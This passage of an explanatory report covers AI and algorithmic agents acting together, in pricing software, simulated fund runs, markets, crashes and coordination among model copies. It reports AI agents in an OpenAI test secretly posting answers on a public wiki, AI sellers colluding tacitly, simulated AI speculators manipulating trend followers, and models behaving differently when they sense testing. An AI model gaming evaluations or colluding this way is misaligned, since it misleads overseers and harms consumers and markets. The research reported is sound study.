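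Comparing adopters with other stations would be misleading if, for example, the stations with the best prospects bought the software first. The team therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, on the assumption that headquarters often help to pay for new technology. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15 per cent on average. Margins rose only at stations with local competitors. Software that only predicted demand better should have helped isolated stations too, so this is good evidence that the software weakened competition.

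The strongest evidence comes from markets with two or three stations:

| Stations that had adopted | Margins compared with markets where none had |
|---|---|
| Some but not all | No increase |
| All | Almost 40 per cent higher |

In a two-station market, average margins therefore stay flat when the first station adopts and rise by almost 40 per cent when the second does. The measured curve becomes a tipping-share curve once the software costs something, because the first adopter pays for a benefit it gets only if its neighbour adopts too. But these margins are averages across a market. A payoff curve would need each station's profit, including the effect of any customers it won or lost by adopting.

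Where all stations had adopted, they became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately but no more likely to follow a price rise, as would be expected if they were punishing price cuts. This evidence is partly circular, because faster reaction to rivals was one of the four signs used to identify adopters. The difference between cuts and rises is more convincing, because the definition of adoption does not require it.

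The method also cannot separate the software's effect from that of any other change a brand made to its pricing policy at all its stations that summer. The estimated effect also differed between versions of the study. An earlier draft by Assad and the same colleagues put the average increase at 9 per cent, and the increase where both of two stations adopted the software at 28 per cent. The direction was the same in both versions, so it is more reliable than the exact figures.

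The data also don't show which software each station used. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations used the same vendor, a2i Systems. Two neighbours with the same product might charge high prices because each program had learned to punish the other, or because the vendor's program was using data from both. American tenants allege something close to the second about RealPage's rent-setting software. Clark and Ershov recommend a census of pricing software to tell these cases apart.

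### Language models as price setters

Language models don't need to learn pricing from scratch. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had them set prices in a repeated game like the one Calvano and colleagues used. The models quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the prompt's wording affected how far above. Concern about starting a price war also contributed to the high prices.

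Sellers can also avoid competition by dividing up the market. *Institutional AI* (2026) builds on a 2024 experiment in which firms run by language models sold several products and remembered earlier rounds. The firms came to specialise in different products without messaging one another. The same paper describes work by Affonso (2026) in which a shopping platform and its sellers separately learned strategies that exploited the biases of customers' AI shopping agents. The platform and sellers gained by acting in different but complementary ways, so a measure of how similarly they acted could have missed the pattern.

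Economists disagree about when such results count as collusion. Calvano and colleagues use the term only if sellers with high prices also reward one another for keeping them up and punish cuts. They point to a 2008 experiment by Waltman and Kaymak in which learning programs restricted output, and so raised prices, even more when they had no memory and could not have punished anyone. Those programs had probably failed to learn the best strategy. Pricing software can make a similar mistake if it ignores rivals when estimating demand, because it underestimates how many customers a high price will drive away.

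How programs experiment also matters. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes studied programs that tried prices mechanically instead of at random. In reply, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues argued in *Algorithmic Collusion* that this difference explained the disagreement, and that programs that explore at random do learn genuine collusion.

Copies of a language model often give the same answer without any incentive to match, as Ballestero and colleagues found, so two copies may charge $30 for a kettle simply because that looks like a normal price. A prompt that mentions long-run profit may also lead the model to draw on what its training data said about price wars. A model's explanation is some evidence of why it chose a price, but it sometimes leaves out considerations that affected the choice.

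Using Calvano and colleagues' controls, a tester can hide the rival's past prices from each model. If prices stay high, punishment isn't keeping them there. The tester can also force one seller to cut its price and check whether the others respond and whether the cut pays. A third control is to replace one copy with a seller that always charges the competitive price. Models that charge $30 from habit will keep losing customers to it, while models that use a punishment strategy should lower their prices.

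### A run on a fund

A group can also end up worse off after passing a tipping share. In a bank run, depositors withdraw because they expect others to withdraw, and investment funds can suffer similar runs. In *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues replaced the investors in a standard model of such a run with AI agents.

The fund has 50 investors with one share each, and 30 of them must decide whether to redeem now or stay. An investor who redeems gets 1. To pay out 1, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, because it is selling in a hurry, and the loss falls on those who stay. If W investors redeem, each of the others gets

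2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W).

Here θ, between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the economic fundamentals, meaning how well the fund's investments are doing. With θ at 0.6, the formula gives these payoffs to one investor:

| Other investors who redeem | Payoff from staying | Gain from redeeming instead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | −0.20 |
| 10 | 1.13 | −0.13 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 29 | 0.79 | +0.21 |

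An investor should therefore redeem only if more than 20 of the other 29 do. This threshold rises with the fundamentals. At θ = 0.52, redeeming is worthwhile if seven others redeem, and at θ = 0.70 it takes 27. Below 0.5, redeeming is always better, and above about 0.77, staying is always better.

If all 30 redeem at θ = 0.6, each gets 1 instead of the 1.20 they would have had by staying, and the 20 investors who had no choice get 0.75. In a second article, *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues call this a "lose-lose" outcome, unlike the "win-win" that sellers reach by holding prices up. Under the shared-policy test, staying is better whenever θ is above 0.5. Under the one-agent test, redeeming is better at 0.6 once a run is under way, which is why a run is hard to stop.

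Q-learning investors did fairly well at first. They all redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was above. That is the best rule for an investor who expects each of the others to redeem or stay at random, with equal probability.

The researchers then added the risk of default. The fund now paid its full return with probability θ and nothing otherwise, instead of a return that varied smoothly with θ. The average return was the same, but the Q-learning investors now all redeemed at much higher values of θ, up to roughly 0.85. They were redeeming even when staying was better whatever the others did.

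The cause is what psychologists call the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never again sat even on a cold one. At θ = 0.8, staying is worth 1.6 on average if everyone stays. The programs had a learning rate of 0.1, so each default cut their score for staying by 10 per cent. Five defaults in a row reduce a score of 1.6 to 0.94, below the guaranteed 1 from redeeming. The chance of a default in every one of any given five rounds is about 1 in 3,000, but training lasted 500,000 rounds. Once a program has switched to redeeming, it can learn that staying is better only by trying it again, which it hardly ever does late in training.

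Since a default hits every investor who stayed, their scores fall together. The first investors to redeem then make staying less valuable for the rest. Both effects help explain why all the investors ended up redeeming. But above 0.77, redeeming loses money however many others do it, so the run there isn't a case of a choice that pays because others make it. The investors all make the same mistake, and a single Q-learning investor might well make it too. The paper's single-investor trial had no default risk, so it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from having a group.

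Making defaults less costly, so that investors recovered 0.75 while the average return stayed the same, stopped the programs from redeeming in the range where staying is always better. Slower learning only delayed the problem. A developer could therefore reduce this kind of run by changing how agents learn from rare losses, without making them less alike.

The language-model investors were 30 separate calls to DeepSeek's R1, all with the same prompt. Default risk hardly affected them, because they calculated average returns instead of learning from experience. They all redeemed when θ was low and all stayed when it was high. They split at values in between, where either choice could be right. Their written reasoning usually gave the tipping point correctly, so they differed over what the others would do. Those that expected the group to reach the better outcome stayed. Those that assumed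 the others were equally likely to stay or redeem, or that planned for the worst case, redeemed.

Copies can therefore disagree even when they receive identical prompts. The researchers had set the models' randomness to its minimum, but tiny numerical differences between calls still led the copies to reason differently. A developer who finds that copies agree on easy cases can't assume they will agree on a close one.

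In another version, each investor received only a private estimate of θ with its own small random error. All the language-model investors now redeemed if their estimate was below some threshold and stayed otherwise. In theory, the threshold for these numbers is about 0.57. The investors all acted alike when θ was far from it, but they still split when θ was close, because some estimates fell on each side. At θ = 0.55, with errors of up to 0.05, 16 redeemed and 14 stayed.

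Private estimates thus led the agents to a common rule, but only sometimes to a common action. The rule may come partly from the wording of the prompt. The researchers introduced the estimates by describing how the errors were distributed, and that description closely matches a well-known family of textbook problems whose standard solution is a threshold. The models often named that family in their reasoning. A story about a fund with the same private estimates but no textbook phrasing would show whether the information or the phrasing led the agents to the rule. Removing the financial setting from the original prompt already changed the results, with fewer investors redeeming.

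### Notes left for later copies

In May and June 2026, AI agents taking a timed test left answers for one another on a small public wiki in Germany. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was running the test and later described the episode as misalignment. Each run of the test had five or six versions of a question that required a figure from a public statistics site, with a wait between them. An agent that had reached the fourth question would write down its questions and answers, and an agent still on the second could use the note to prepare.

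De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, analysed the public record of these edits. After removing three human accounts, they counted 13,661 edits under 3,099 usernames. SiliconANGLE reports a larger count from the researchers who first documented the episode: about 18,000 posts across several sites under more than 3,700 names. Many of the agents weren't helping with the test, and 753 usernames were used on a single evening to store links to a government data set. De Marzo and colleagues therefore concentrated on the 1,201 usernames that edited a page about a test question at least once. Even this isn't an exact count of agents, because some runs changed their names.

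Volunteers later found signs of similar activity on at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*. Most of the finds were small, and many had not been independently confirmed.

An agent had little to gain by leaving an answer, because usernames were typically active for about two hours and an agent remembered nothing once its run ended. The answers helped other runs of the same task that were further behind or had not yet started. An agent could benefit from reading others' notes, but it could do that without writing any. Sharing answers also hurt OpenAI, since it makes a test a poor measure of ability, and the wiki's moderator had thousands of pages to delete.

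An invented example shows the payoff curve. Suppose that writing a note costs a run 1, that a useful note is worth 10 to a run that finds one, and that a run has 20 others ahead of it. If each of those writes with probability x, the chance that at least one has left a note is 1 − (1 − x)²⁰. Following the policy of reading notes and writing with probability x is then worth, on average,

10[1 − (1 − x)²⁰] − x.

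The one-agent test gives −1 whatever share of agents write, because writing lowers an agent's own score and brings it nothing in return. The shared-policy test gives 0 if no agents write, 9 if all do, and a maximum of 9.7 when about a quarter do. A few writers are enough, since a second copy of the same answer adds nothing. Writing would tend to die out if a developer judged each run by its own score, but it could spread if the developer judged a whole policy by the average score of all its runs.

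These figures only illustrate the structure. De Marzo and colleagues studied where and how agents wrote, but did not measure whether the notes raised anyone's score.

They found that agents copied one another, choosing each option with a probability close to its share of what they could see. A page that accounted for a fifth of the last 100 edits on the wiki's list of recent changes had about a one-in-five chance of being the next page an agent joined. If six of the last thirty usernames contained the word "Scout", about a fifth of newcomers used it too. Agents responded mainly to what was visible at that moment. Among pages with similar numbers of past writers, one with ten recent entries in the list was about eight times as likely to attract an agent as one with a single entry. Among equally visible pages, past popularity mattered much less.

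For wording, the researchers fitted the rule

P(A) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B)ρ,

where ρ is the share of form A already on the page, and μ_A and μ_B are the chances that an agent writes A or B out of its own habit. If both habits are zero, the expected share of A never changes. It wanders at random, and whichever form the first writers happened to use has the best chance of winning. If the habits are strong, they pull the share back to μ_A/(μ_A + μ_B), wherever it began. The two habits added up to 0.09 on average for names that the agents had invented on the wiki, such as "R4" for the fourth question, and to 0.28 for matters of style such as capital letters. Invented terms should therefore be the easiest to influence by writing first. De Marzo and colleagues regard this as a safety risk, because a stranger could plant a convention without any access to the models, although they infer the risk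 from the copying rule and did not observe anyone doing it.

This rule doesn't depend on a payoff. "R4" and "#4" would have worked equally well, so the agents' agreement on one of them doesn't show that it was better. The rule also doesn't explain why the agents wrote at all, since the analysis includes only those that did.

Agents on the same page used the same form more often than agents on different pages, as expected if they imitated each other. But agents on the same page were also usually working on the same task. An agent answering questions about OECD data has a reason to put "OECD" in its name whether or not others have, and a task's data source may affect how agents write numbers. Imitation is the more likely explanation for arbitrary terms like "R4", but a shared task could explain part of the rest. Only an experiment that showed different pages to agents with the same task could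 separate the effect of imitation from that of the task.

### Acting together without a message

Copies might also act together without a wiki, history or punishment if each reasons that the others will choose as it does. The usual setting for this argument is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

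Suppose a player expects the other to make the same choice with probability p. Cooperating is worth 3p on average, and defecting is worth p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 4p. Cooperating is therefore worth more if p exceeds 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

A high rate of agreement doesn't by itself meet this condition. If two copies each cooperate 90 per cent of the time, independently, they agree in 82 per cent of games. But the other copy then cooperates with probability 0.9 whatever the first one does, so cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 4.6. What matters is how much more likely the other is to cooperate when the first one does. If copies cooperate at an overall rate m, and their choices have a correlation of r, cooperating is worth more when

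r > (1 + m)/(3 + m).

This threshold is always between 1/3 and 1/2. When m is one half, it is 3/7, which corresponds to a matching probability of 5/7. The correlation has to hold given everything the agent already knows, so correlation that arises only because copies read the same news doesn't count.

The calculation uses evidential decision theory, under which an agent should choose the action it would be most pleased to learn it had taken. Causal decision theorists reject this approach because one copy's choice has no effect on the other's. If the other copy cooperates, defecting brings 5 instead of 3, and if the other defects, defecting brings 1 instead of 0. On their view, cooperating may be evidence that the other copy cooperates too, but an agent shouldn't give up money to get that evidence.

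The evidential theorist can reply that two copies who reason evidentially get 3 each, while two who reason causally get 1 each. The causal theorist answers that the first pair do better because each faces a cooperative partner, and that either would have got 5 by defecting. The causal argument is hard to reject if an agent sees itself as choosing only its own move. If it sees itself as choosing the policy both copies follow in this situation, then both moves depend on its decision. The two theories agree that a developer who wants the copies to do well should make them cooperate with each other, because the developer's update causes both copies to change.

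On the wiki, even the evidential argument gives an agent little reason to write. Its choice to write would normally be evidence that earlier copies had written too, but once it has opened the page, it already knows whether they left notes it can use. The case for writing has to rest on choosing one policy for all runs, as if none had yet looked at the page. Some decision theorists defend this kind of reasoning, which they call updateless. The agents on the wiki need not have reasoned this way, since a general habit of being helpful would produce the same notes.

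In *Similarity-Based Cooperative Equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) found a route to cooperation that a causal decision theorist can accept. Before they play, both agents see a number that measures how different their policies are. Each can then follow a rule such as "cooperate if the difference is small, and otherwise defect". If one agent changes its policy to exploit the other, the number rises, which causes the other to defect. The researchers proved that this single number allows the same cooperative outcomes as letting each agent read the other's full program, and they trained simple neural networks to cooperate this way.

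With a perfect signal and the payoffs above, an agent that follows the rule earns 3 against another follower and 1 against an agent that always defects. A constant defector earns 1 against everybody. If a share x of agents follow the rule, its advantage is 2x, so a lone follower loses nothing and gains as soon as others join. A faulty signal brings back a tipping share. Suppose it wrongly reports a defector as similar with probability e, but never misses a real follower. The advantage becomes

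(2 − 3e)x − e,

and the tipping share is e/(2 − 3e). With an error rate of 10 per cent it is about 6 per cent, which copies of any popular model would easily exceed. At an error rate of 40 per cent it is 50 per cent.

There is still little evidence that deployed models reason about their copies. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, telling models that their partner was an identical copy made little difference, although the task involved no temptation to defect. If pricing agents did come to reason this way, the usual test for collusion could miss it. Twelve copies might all charge $30 for a kettle because each expects the others to do the same. If a tester forced one to cut its price, the others might not punish the cut, and the tester could wrongly conclude that the high price was a mistake. A better test would be to tell the agents, truthfully, that their rivals now run a different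 model, and see whether the price falls.

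## Automated trading and market crashes

Sellers who hold a price up together all gain, but traders who follow the same strategy usually hurt one another, because each one's orders move the price against the others. The strategy works while few people use it and becomes dangerous when many users have to sell at once. This happened in different ways in the American market crises of October 1987, August 2007 and May 2010. The trading programs involved mostly followed rules that people had written. AI agents that work out their own strategies are newer, and nearly all the evidence about them comes from simulations.

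### How a selling rule feeds on itself

Suppose many investors use a rule that sells shares when the price falls.

1. Bad news lowers the price.
2. The rule compares the new price with the old one and sells.
3. The sale lowers the price again, because buyers will take the extra shares only at a discount.
4. The rule registers this second fall and sells more.

If each 1 per cent fall in price triggers sales that cause a further 0.5 per cent fall, bad news that lowers the price by 1 per cent leads to further falls of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 per cent and so on. The total fall approaches 2 per cent. In general, if each 1 per cent fall causes a further fall of g per cent, the total is 1/(1 − g) per cent.

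| Further fall caused by each 1% fall (g) | Total fall after a 1% shock |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% |
| 0.75% | 4% |
| 0.9% | 10% |
| 0.95% | 20% |
| 0.99% | 100% |
| 1% or more | No limit |

Real prices don't fall by 100 per cent in this way, because bargain hunters start to buy and the sellers run out of shares. But as g approaches 1, the loop takes longer to die out, and small changes in g have a larger effect on the total fall. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.55 increases the total fall from 2 to 2.2 per cent, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total from 10 to 20 per cent.

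The value of g depends on how many investors use the rule. In 1987, the typical rule required selling at least 20 per cent of a portfolio after a 10 per cent fall, or roughly 2 per cent for each 1 per cent fall. If investors with $60 billion of shares follow it, a 1 per cent fall triggers sales of $1.2 billion. If it takes $2.4 billion of sales to lower the market by 1 per cent, g is 0.5 and the total fall is 2 per cent. With $90 billion under the rule, g is 0.75 and the total fall is 4 per cent. With $15 billion, the total fall is only 1.14 per cent.

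Buyers matter as much as sellers. If half of the buyers withdraw, $1.2 billion of sales is enough to lower the market by 1 per cent, and g reaches 1 when portfolios that follow the rule hold $60 billion. An investor who tests the rule on a single portfolio will not see this effect, because one portfolio's sales barely move the price.

### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

The rule in 1987 was portfolio insurance. A pension fund used a computer model to calculate how much of its money to keep in shares at each level of the market, so it sold as prices fell and bought as they rose. This imitated a put option, a contract that lets its owner sell at a fixed price. In stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, a staff member of the official investigation explains that the strategy was supposed to cost less than buying the option. That depended on the fund finding buyers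 near the current price whenever it needed to sell, and a single fund could reasonably expect to find them.

Assets under portfolio insurance more than quadrupled during 1987, to between $60 billion and $90 billion, according to the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988). Pension funds that adopted it typically also bought more shares, because they expected they could sell quickly. Adoption therefore helped push prices up before the crash and left the funds with more to sell.

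The users acted together because their models had similar rules and the same input, the market price. From Wednesday 14 to Friday 16 October, share prices fell by about 10 per cent after a poor trade figure and a proposal to tax takeovers more heavily. The insurers mostly sold futures, contracts whose value follows a share index. They sold the equivalent of $530 million of shares on Wednesday, $965 million on Thursday and $2.1 billion on Friday. The task force calculated that, under their models, they should have sold at least $12 billion by then, so they had more than $8 billion left to sell. One adviser told a client to sell 70 per cent of its remaining shares on Monday.

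Other traders could work out that the insurers would have to sell, and some sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices. When a wave of selling is predictable, traders gain more from selling early if others still have more to sell. Redeeming early worked similarly in Anand and colleagues' simulated fund.

On Monday 19 October, the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 per cent. Portfolio insurers made roughly 40 per cent of the futures sales that did not come from market makers, the dealers who stand ready to buy and sell. Arbitrage spread the insurers' selling to the stock exchange. When futures became cheaper than the shares behind them, arbitrageurs bought futures and sold shares, which lowered share prices and triggered more sales by the insurers. The task force blamed an "illusion of liquidity", since each insurer had counted on buyers who could not absorb everyone's sales at once.

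Carlson (2007), in *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, describes how the fall ended. Before trading opened on Tuesday, the Federal Reserve promised to supply the financial system with cash. Share prices rose at the opening but then fell again. Exchanges in Chicago suspended trading in index options at 11.45 a.m. and in index futures at 12.15 p.m., and shares began to recover. When futures trading resumed just after 1 p.m., shares fell once more. They began a lasting rise later that afternoon, after enough companies had announced plans to buy back their own shares.

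Share prices rose during the suspension and fell after it, which fits the idea that futures selling was driving them down. But the suspension also removed the discouraging futures prices from traders' screens, so these movements do not isolate the insurers' effect.

Investigators disagreed about how much of the crash to blame on the loop. *Stock Market Crashes (1993)*, a Boston Fed article, calls this "cascade theory" perhaps the most widely held explanation. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, thought that portfolio insurance had made selling faster and more concentrated and had deterred buyers, who couldn't tell how much more selling was to come. The Chicago futures exchange accepted that the insurers had sold heavily but said that this could not explain the size of the crash. The acting head of the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading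 Commission (CFTC), told Congress that actual trading did not follow the pattern the theory requires. The exchange and its regulator had an interest in defending futures, but some evidence supported them. On Monday morning, a single mutual fund group accounted for about a quarter of the first half-hour's share trading, because its customers were withdrawing money. Many investors also told the economist Robert Shiller that they had reacted to the falling prices, so the same loop operated without computers too.

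### The quantitative funds of August 2007

The funds that lost money in August 2007 were meant to be unaffected by whether the market rose or fell. They bought shares that their models rated as cheap and bet against an equal value of shares rated as expensive, so they profited if the first group did better than the second. From 6 to 9 August, some of the most successful of these funds reported record losses. CXO Advisory, an investment research site, puts the losses at 5 to 30 per cent in one month.

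Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a simple version of the strategy with historical share prices. Its simulated profits had declined steadily since 1995, arguably because the funds using it had grown in number and size. The decline is an example of the crowded payoff curve in a real market, although the simulation cannot rule out other causes.

Funds responded to lower returns by borrowing more, which made the crowding dangerous. If the strategy earns 5 per cent a year, a fund with $2 invested for every $1 of its clients' money earns them 10 per cent, ignoring borrowing costs. If crowding halves the return to 2.5 per cent, the fund needs $4 invested for every $1 to earn them the same 10 per cent.

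If the investments lose 5 per cent, the less indebted fund loses 10 cents of its clients' dollar. That leaves $1.90 of investments and 90 cents of clients' money, so the fund must sell 10 cents' worth, or 5 per cent of its investments, to get back to two to one. The more indebted fund loses 20 cents. That leaves $3.80 of investments and 80 cents of clients' money, so it must sell 60 cents' worth, or 16 per cent of its investments, to get back to four to one. By making funds borrow more, crowding increases g in the feedback loop even if no new fund joins.

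Khandani and Lo think that one or more large funds started the losses by closing their positions quickly, perhaps to raise cash for lenders. A fund that does this sells the shares it has bought and buys back those it has bet against. Both trades cause losses for every fund with similar positions, and some of those funds then have to reduce their positions too. This can happen even if no fund imitates another or knows that the others exist.

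In a follow-up paper, Khandani and Lo (2011) traced the selling to two bursts. The first lasted 45 minutes on the morning of 1 August, and the second ran from the opening of trading until 1 p.m. on 6 August. They also found signs that firms which normally take the other side of trades began to withdraw on 8 August. A simulated market-making strategy lost money that week, though it was profitable before and afterwards.

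The losing strategies rebounded sharply on 10 August, but funds that had already cut their positions missed much of the recovery. Khandani and Lo regard the rebound as support for their explanation, because prices pushed down by forced sales should recover when the sales stop, unlike prices that fall on bad news. Their explanation is still a hypothesis, because they inferred the sales from share prices and simulated returns, without records of what each fund traded, and could not identify the fund that sold first.

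### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already down more than 4 per cent fell another 5 to 6 per cent in minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. The official report, which the SEC and the CFTC published jointly that September, begins with a mutual fund company that started a program at 2.32 p.m. to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

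Linking sales to volume makes sense as long as heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. That afternoon, much of the volume came from high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds and avoid holding many contracts. This approach also works well for each firm, as long as someone else is willing to hold what it sells. When no such buyers appeared, the high-frequency traders sold to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all the volume, and ended with only about 200 more than they started with. The official report argues that this trading raised the volume and so made the fund's program sell faster. The loop therefore involved volume as well as price, and it connected two different strategies rather than many users of the same one.

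At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds. Futures prices then stabilised and began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling for some minutes because automated traders had withdrawn, and a few sold for a cent.

The cause of this crash is more disputed than that of the 1987 crash. CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, objected that the fund's program had accounted for less than 9 per cent of trading while it ran and had made over half of its sales as prices were recovering. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examined records of individual futures trades and found that high-frequency traders did not change their behaviour when prices fell. On this evidence, they did not start the crash, but they did not absorb the selling either. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from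 London, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, a practice known as spoofing, and said that these orders had contributed to the fall. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing. But he had spoofed on many other days without a crash, so his orders were probably a contributing cause at most.

### How much trading AI agents do now

Nobody has a reliable figure for how much trading AI agents control. According to Goldstein's paper for the European Central Bank, *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (2026), data on which traders use which algorithms are not available. Figures for automated trading as a whole don't measure this, because they include programs that only follow instructions written by people.

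Available descriptions suggest that AI's share of trading is still small. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2026), a presentation by two Federal Reserve economists, says that adoption is at an early stage and has yet to affect whole markets. At the Atlanta Fed's May 2026 panel, *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?*, the investor Paul Kedrosky also called AI's presence in trading relatively small. He added that in his own simulation, AI traders with about 6 per cent of the market were enough to cause repeated crises, because they all watched the whole market at once. He did not describe the simulation in enough detail to check the figure.

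Kedrosky also reported that profitable opportunities disappear almost as soon as they emerge on the betting sites Kalshi and Polymarket, where people use AI to write and revise trading programs. One of his examples was betting on which words an official would say at a press conference. Gamblers put too much money on words they recognised, so a program could profit by always betting against them. His account is an anecdote, but it describes the same kind of crowding that reduced the quantitative funds' profits, on a much shorter timescale.

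### Language models herd less than professionals

Central banks and other official bodies have warned that AI traders might herd, that is, follow other traders instead of their own information. Hansen and Lee tested this by using four language models to repeat an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals. An asset turns out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private signal that is right 70 per cent of the time, sees what earlier traders did, and chooses whether to buy, sell or do nothing.

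In one version, everyone knows there is news about the asset, and following one's own signal is always the best choice. The models did so in 61 per cent of decisions and the professionals in 46 per cent. The models never herded, while the professionals did in about 5 per cent of decisions. In the second version, news is rare. The dealer who sets the price can't tell whether earlier trades reflected news, so the price adjusts too slowly and herding can be profitable. The models followed their own signals in 97 per cent of decisions and again never herded. The professionals followed theirs in 51 per cent and herded in about 6 per cent.

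The models' restraint in the second version was a mistake. In one case, four earlier traders had bought, one had sold, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose to sell if its own signal was bad, because it calculated that the asset would then be worth 30. It ignored the earlier purchases, which put the expected value at 83 even with a bad signal.

When Hansen and Lee used a prompt to guide the models towards the most profitable decisions, the models herded 47 per cent of the time and their average payoff rose from 3.80 to 14.95. The guided runs offered more than twice as many chances to herd profitably, so the prompt may not explain the whole difference. Still, developers who select trading agents for profit could end up with agents that herd much more than the originals. The four models are now old, and newer ones may take the trading history into account without guidance.

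Hansen and Lee suggest that AI traders could make markets less correlated because they rely on private information, but this holds only if their information differs. The experiment gave each trader a separate signal, whereas traders in a real market often read the same news. If 97 per cent follow the same signal, nearly all of them trade in the same direction without any herding. Ross and colleagues found this kind of similarity between the trades of different models.

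Models can also misread signals in the same way. When green meant good news and red meant bad, they followed their signals 99 per cent of the time. When Hansen and Lee swapped the colours, the figure fell to 51 per cent, and in a quarter of decisions the models did the opposite of what both signals indicated. The swapped version is plausible because Chinese trading screens show rising prices in red.

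### Bubbles in simulated markets

A bubble can form even if no trader copies another, because a high price may lead traders to expect an even higher one. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) gave 20 copies of a model an asset worth 14 units, let them trade for 30 rounds, and compared the results with those of 19 groups of people.

The average price in the human groups typically differed from the true value by about 21 units. The difference was less than 1 for copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about 5 for copies of GPT-3.5. The price kept rising in the GPT-3.5 market, rose and crashed in the Grok-2 market, and fell well below the true value before recovering in the Gemini 1.5 Pro market. When six models traded together, prices stayed near 14 in two runs, but a bubble formed in the third, though it was smaller than those people usually create. Three runs are too few to estimate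 how often bubbles form when these models trade together.

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 models, including newer ones, in a market where expectations help to set the price. In each of 50 rounds, six agents forecast the next price, and the current price is

price = (average forecast + 3)/1.05.

An agent earns more the closer its forecast is to the actual price. If all six agents always forecast 60, the price is 60, which is the asset's true value. If they all always forecast 100, the price is about 98, and each agent earns 93 per cent of the maximum. An agent that switched to 60 while the other five stayed at 100 would miss the price by about 32 and earn nothing. Forecasting the true value therefore pays only if enough of the other agents do it too.

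Some of the most advanced models settled on the true value when they traded only with their own copies. Others produced bubbles, which Saxena and colleagues defined as a price above 300 for at least three rounds in a row. In mixed markets, the same combination of models could produce a price that settled near 60 in one run and repeated bubbles in another. Bubbles sometimes formed even when only a minority of the agents came from models that produced them when trading with their own copies.

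The advanced models contributed to these bubbles by starting to follow trends when the agents around them did. This improved their forecasts and earnings but could make prices swing more. The result complicates the case for diversity, since a market of mixed agents can be less stable than one of identical agents. But this market's rules reward agreement, whereas a trader in a real market can profit by betting that a bubble will burst.

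### AI speculators that exploit trend followers

The traders who sold ahead of the portfolio insurers in 1987 were trying to profit from other people's predictable rules. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji have simulated AI speculators that learn to do this together. These agents receive private information about an asset's value and learn by trial and error, without exchanging messages.

In the team's first simulations, the agents used Q-learning, as Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs did. They learned to trade cautiously on their information, which kept the price from revealing it too soon and left more profit for all of them. Goldstein describes two ways this happened. When prices contained little random noise, the agents learned that aggressive trading would push the price past a threshold and provoke the others to trade aggressively too. When prices were very noisy, a few bad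 results taught them to avoid aggressive trading altogether, much as the programs in Anand and colleagues' simulation learned to avoid staying in the fund. Goldstein calls this second mechanism "artificial stupidity". At moderate levels of noise, the agents competed.

AI traders that learn in the same market can also reduce each other's profits. *Deep Learning to Trade (2025)* simulates traders that experiment with different strategies. Each trader's experiments add noise to the prices the others learn from, so when many interact, they earn less than the best possible profit.

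The more recent simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji add planning, the ability to anticipate how today's trades will change tomorrow's market. Some of the other investors follow trends, buying after prices rise and selling after they fall. The speculators learned to use them in the following way:

1. The speculators learn that the asset has become more valuable.
2. They all buy more than the news justifies, and the price rises above the new value.
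3. Trend followers see the rise and buy.
4. The speculators sell to them at the inflated price, which then returns to the true value.

Suppose a share's value rises from 100 to 104. If speculators buy at an average of 103 and sell to trend followers at 107, they make 4 on each share, and a trend follower who keeps the shares until the price returns to 104 loses 3 on each. A speculator trading alone would probably move the price too little to attract many trend followers, so the strategy depends on other speculators doing the same.

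*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) identifies two obstacles to such a scheme. Once the bubble is large, each speculator has an incentive to abandon the plan and sell before the others. If no large bubble forms, the speculators have little to withhold as punishment from one that abandons the plan. The simulated agents overcame both obstacles with rules that respond to the price, a more complex version of the thresholds in the first simulations. They arrived at the destabilising strategy when trend following was strong.

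These results show that coordinated manipulation is possible without an agreement, but they don't show that AI agents do it in real markets. The speculators are few and well informed, and real trend followers who kept losing money might change their strategy or run out of funds. Goldstein argues that such experiments are quite credible guides to real markets because AI agents don't know whether they are in a laboratory. That is reasonable for Q-learning programs, which only keep scores for the actions they have tried, but less so for language models. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) cites evaluations in which some advanced models behaved differently when they had signs that someone was testing them.

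## Shared recommendations and rankings

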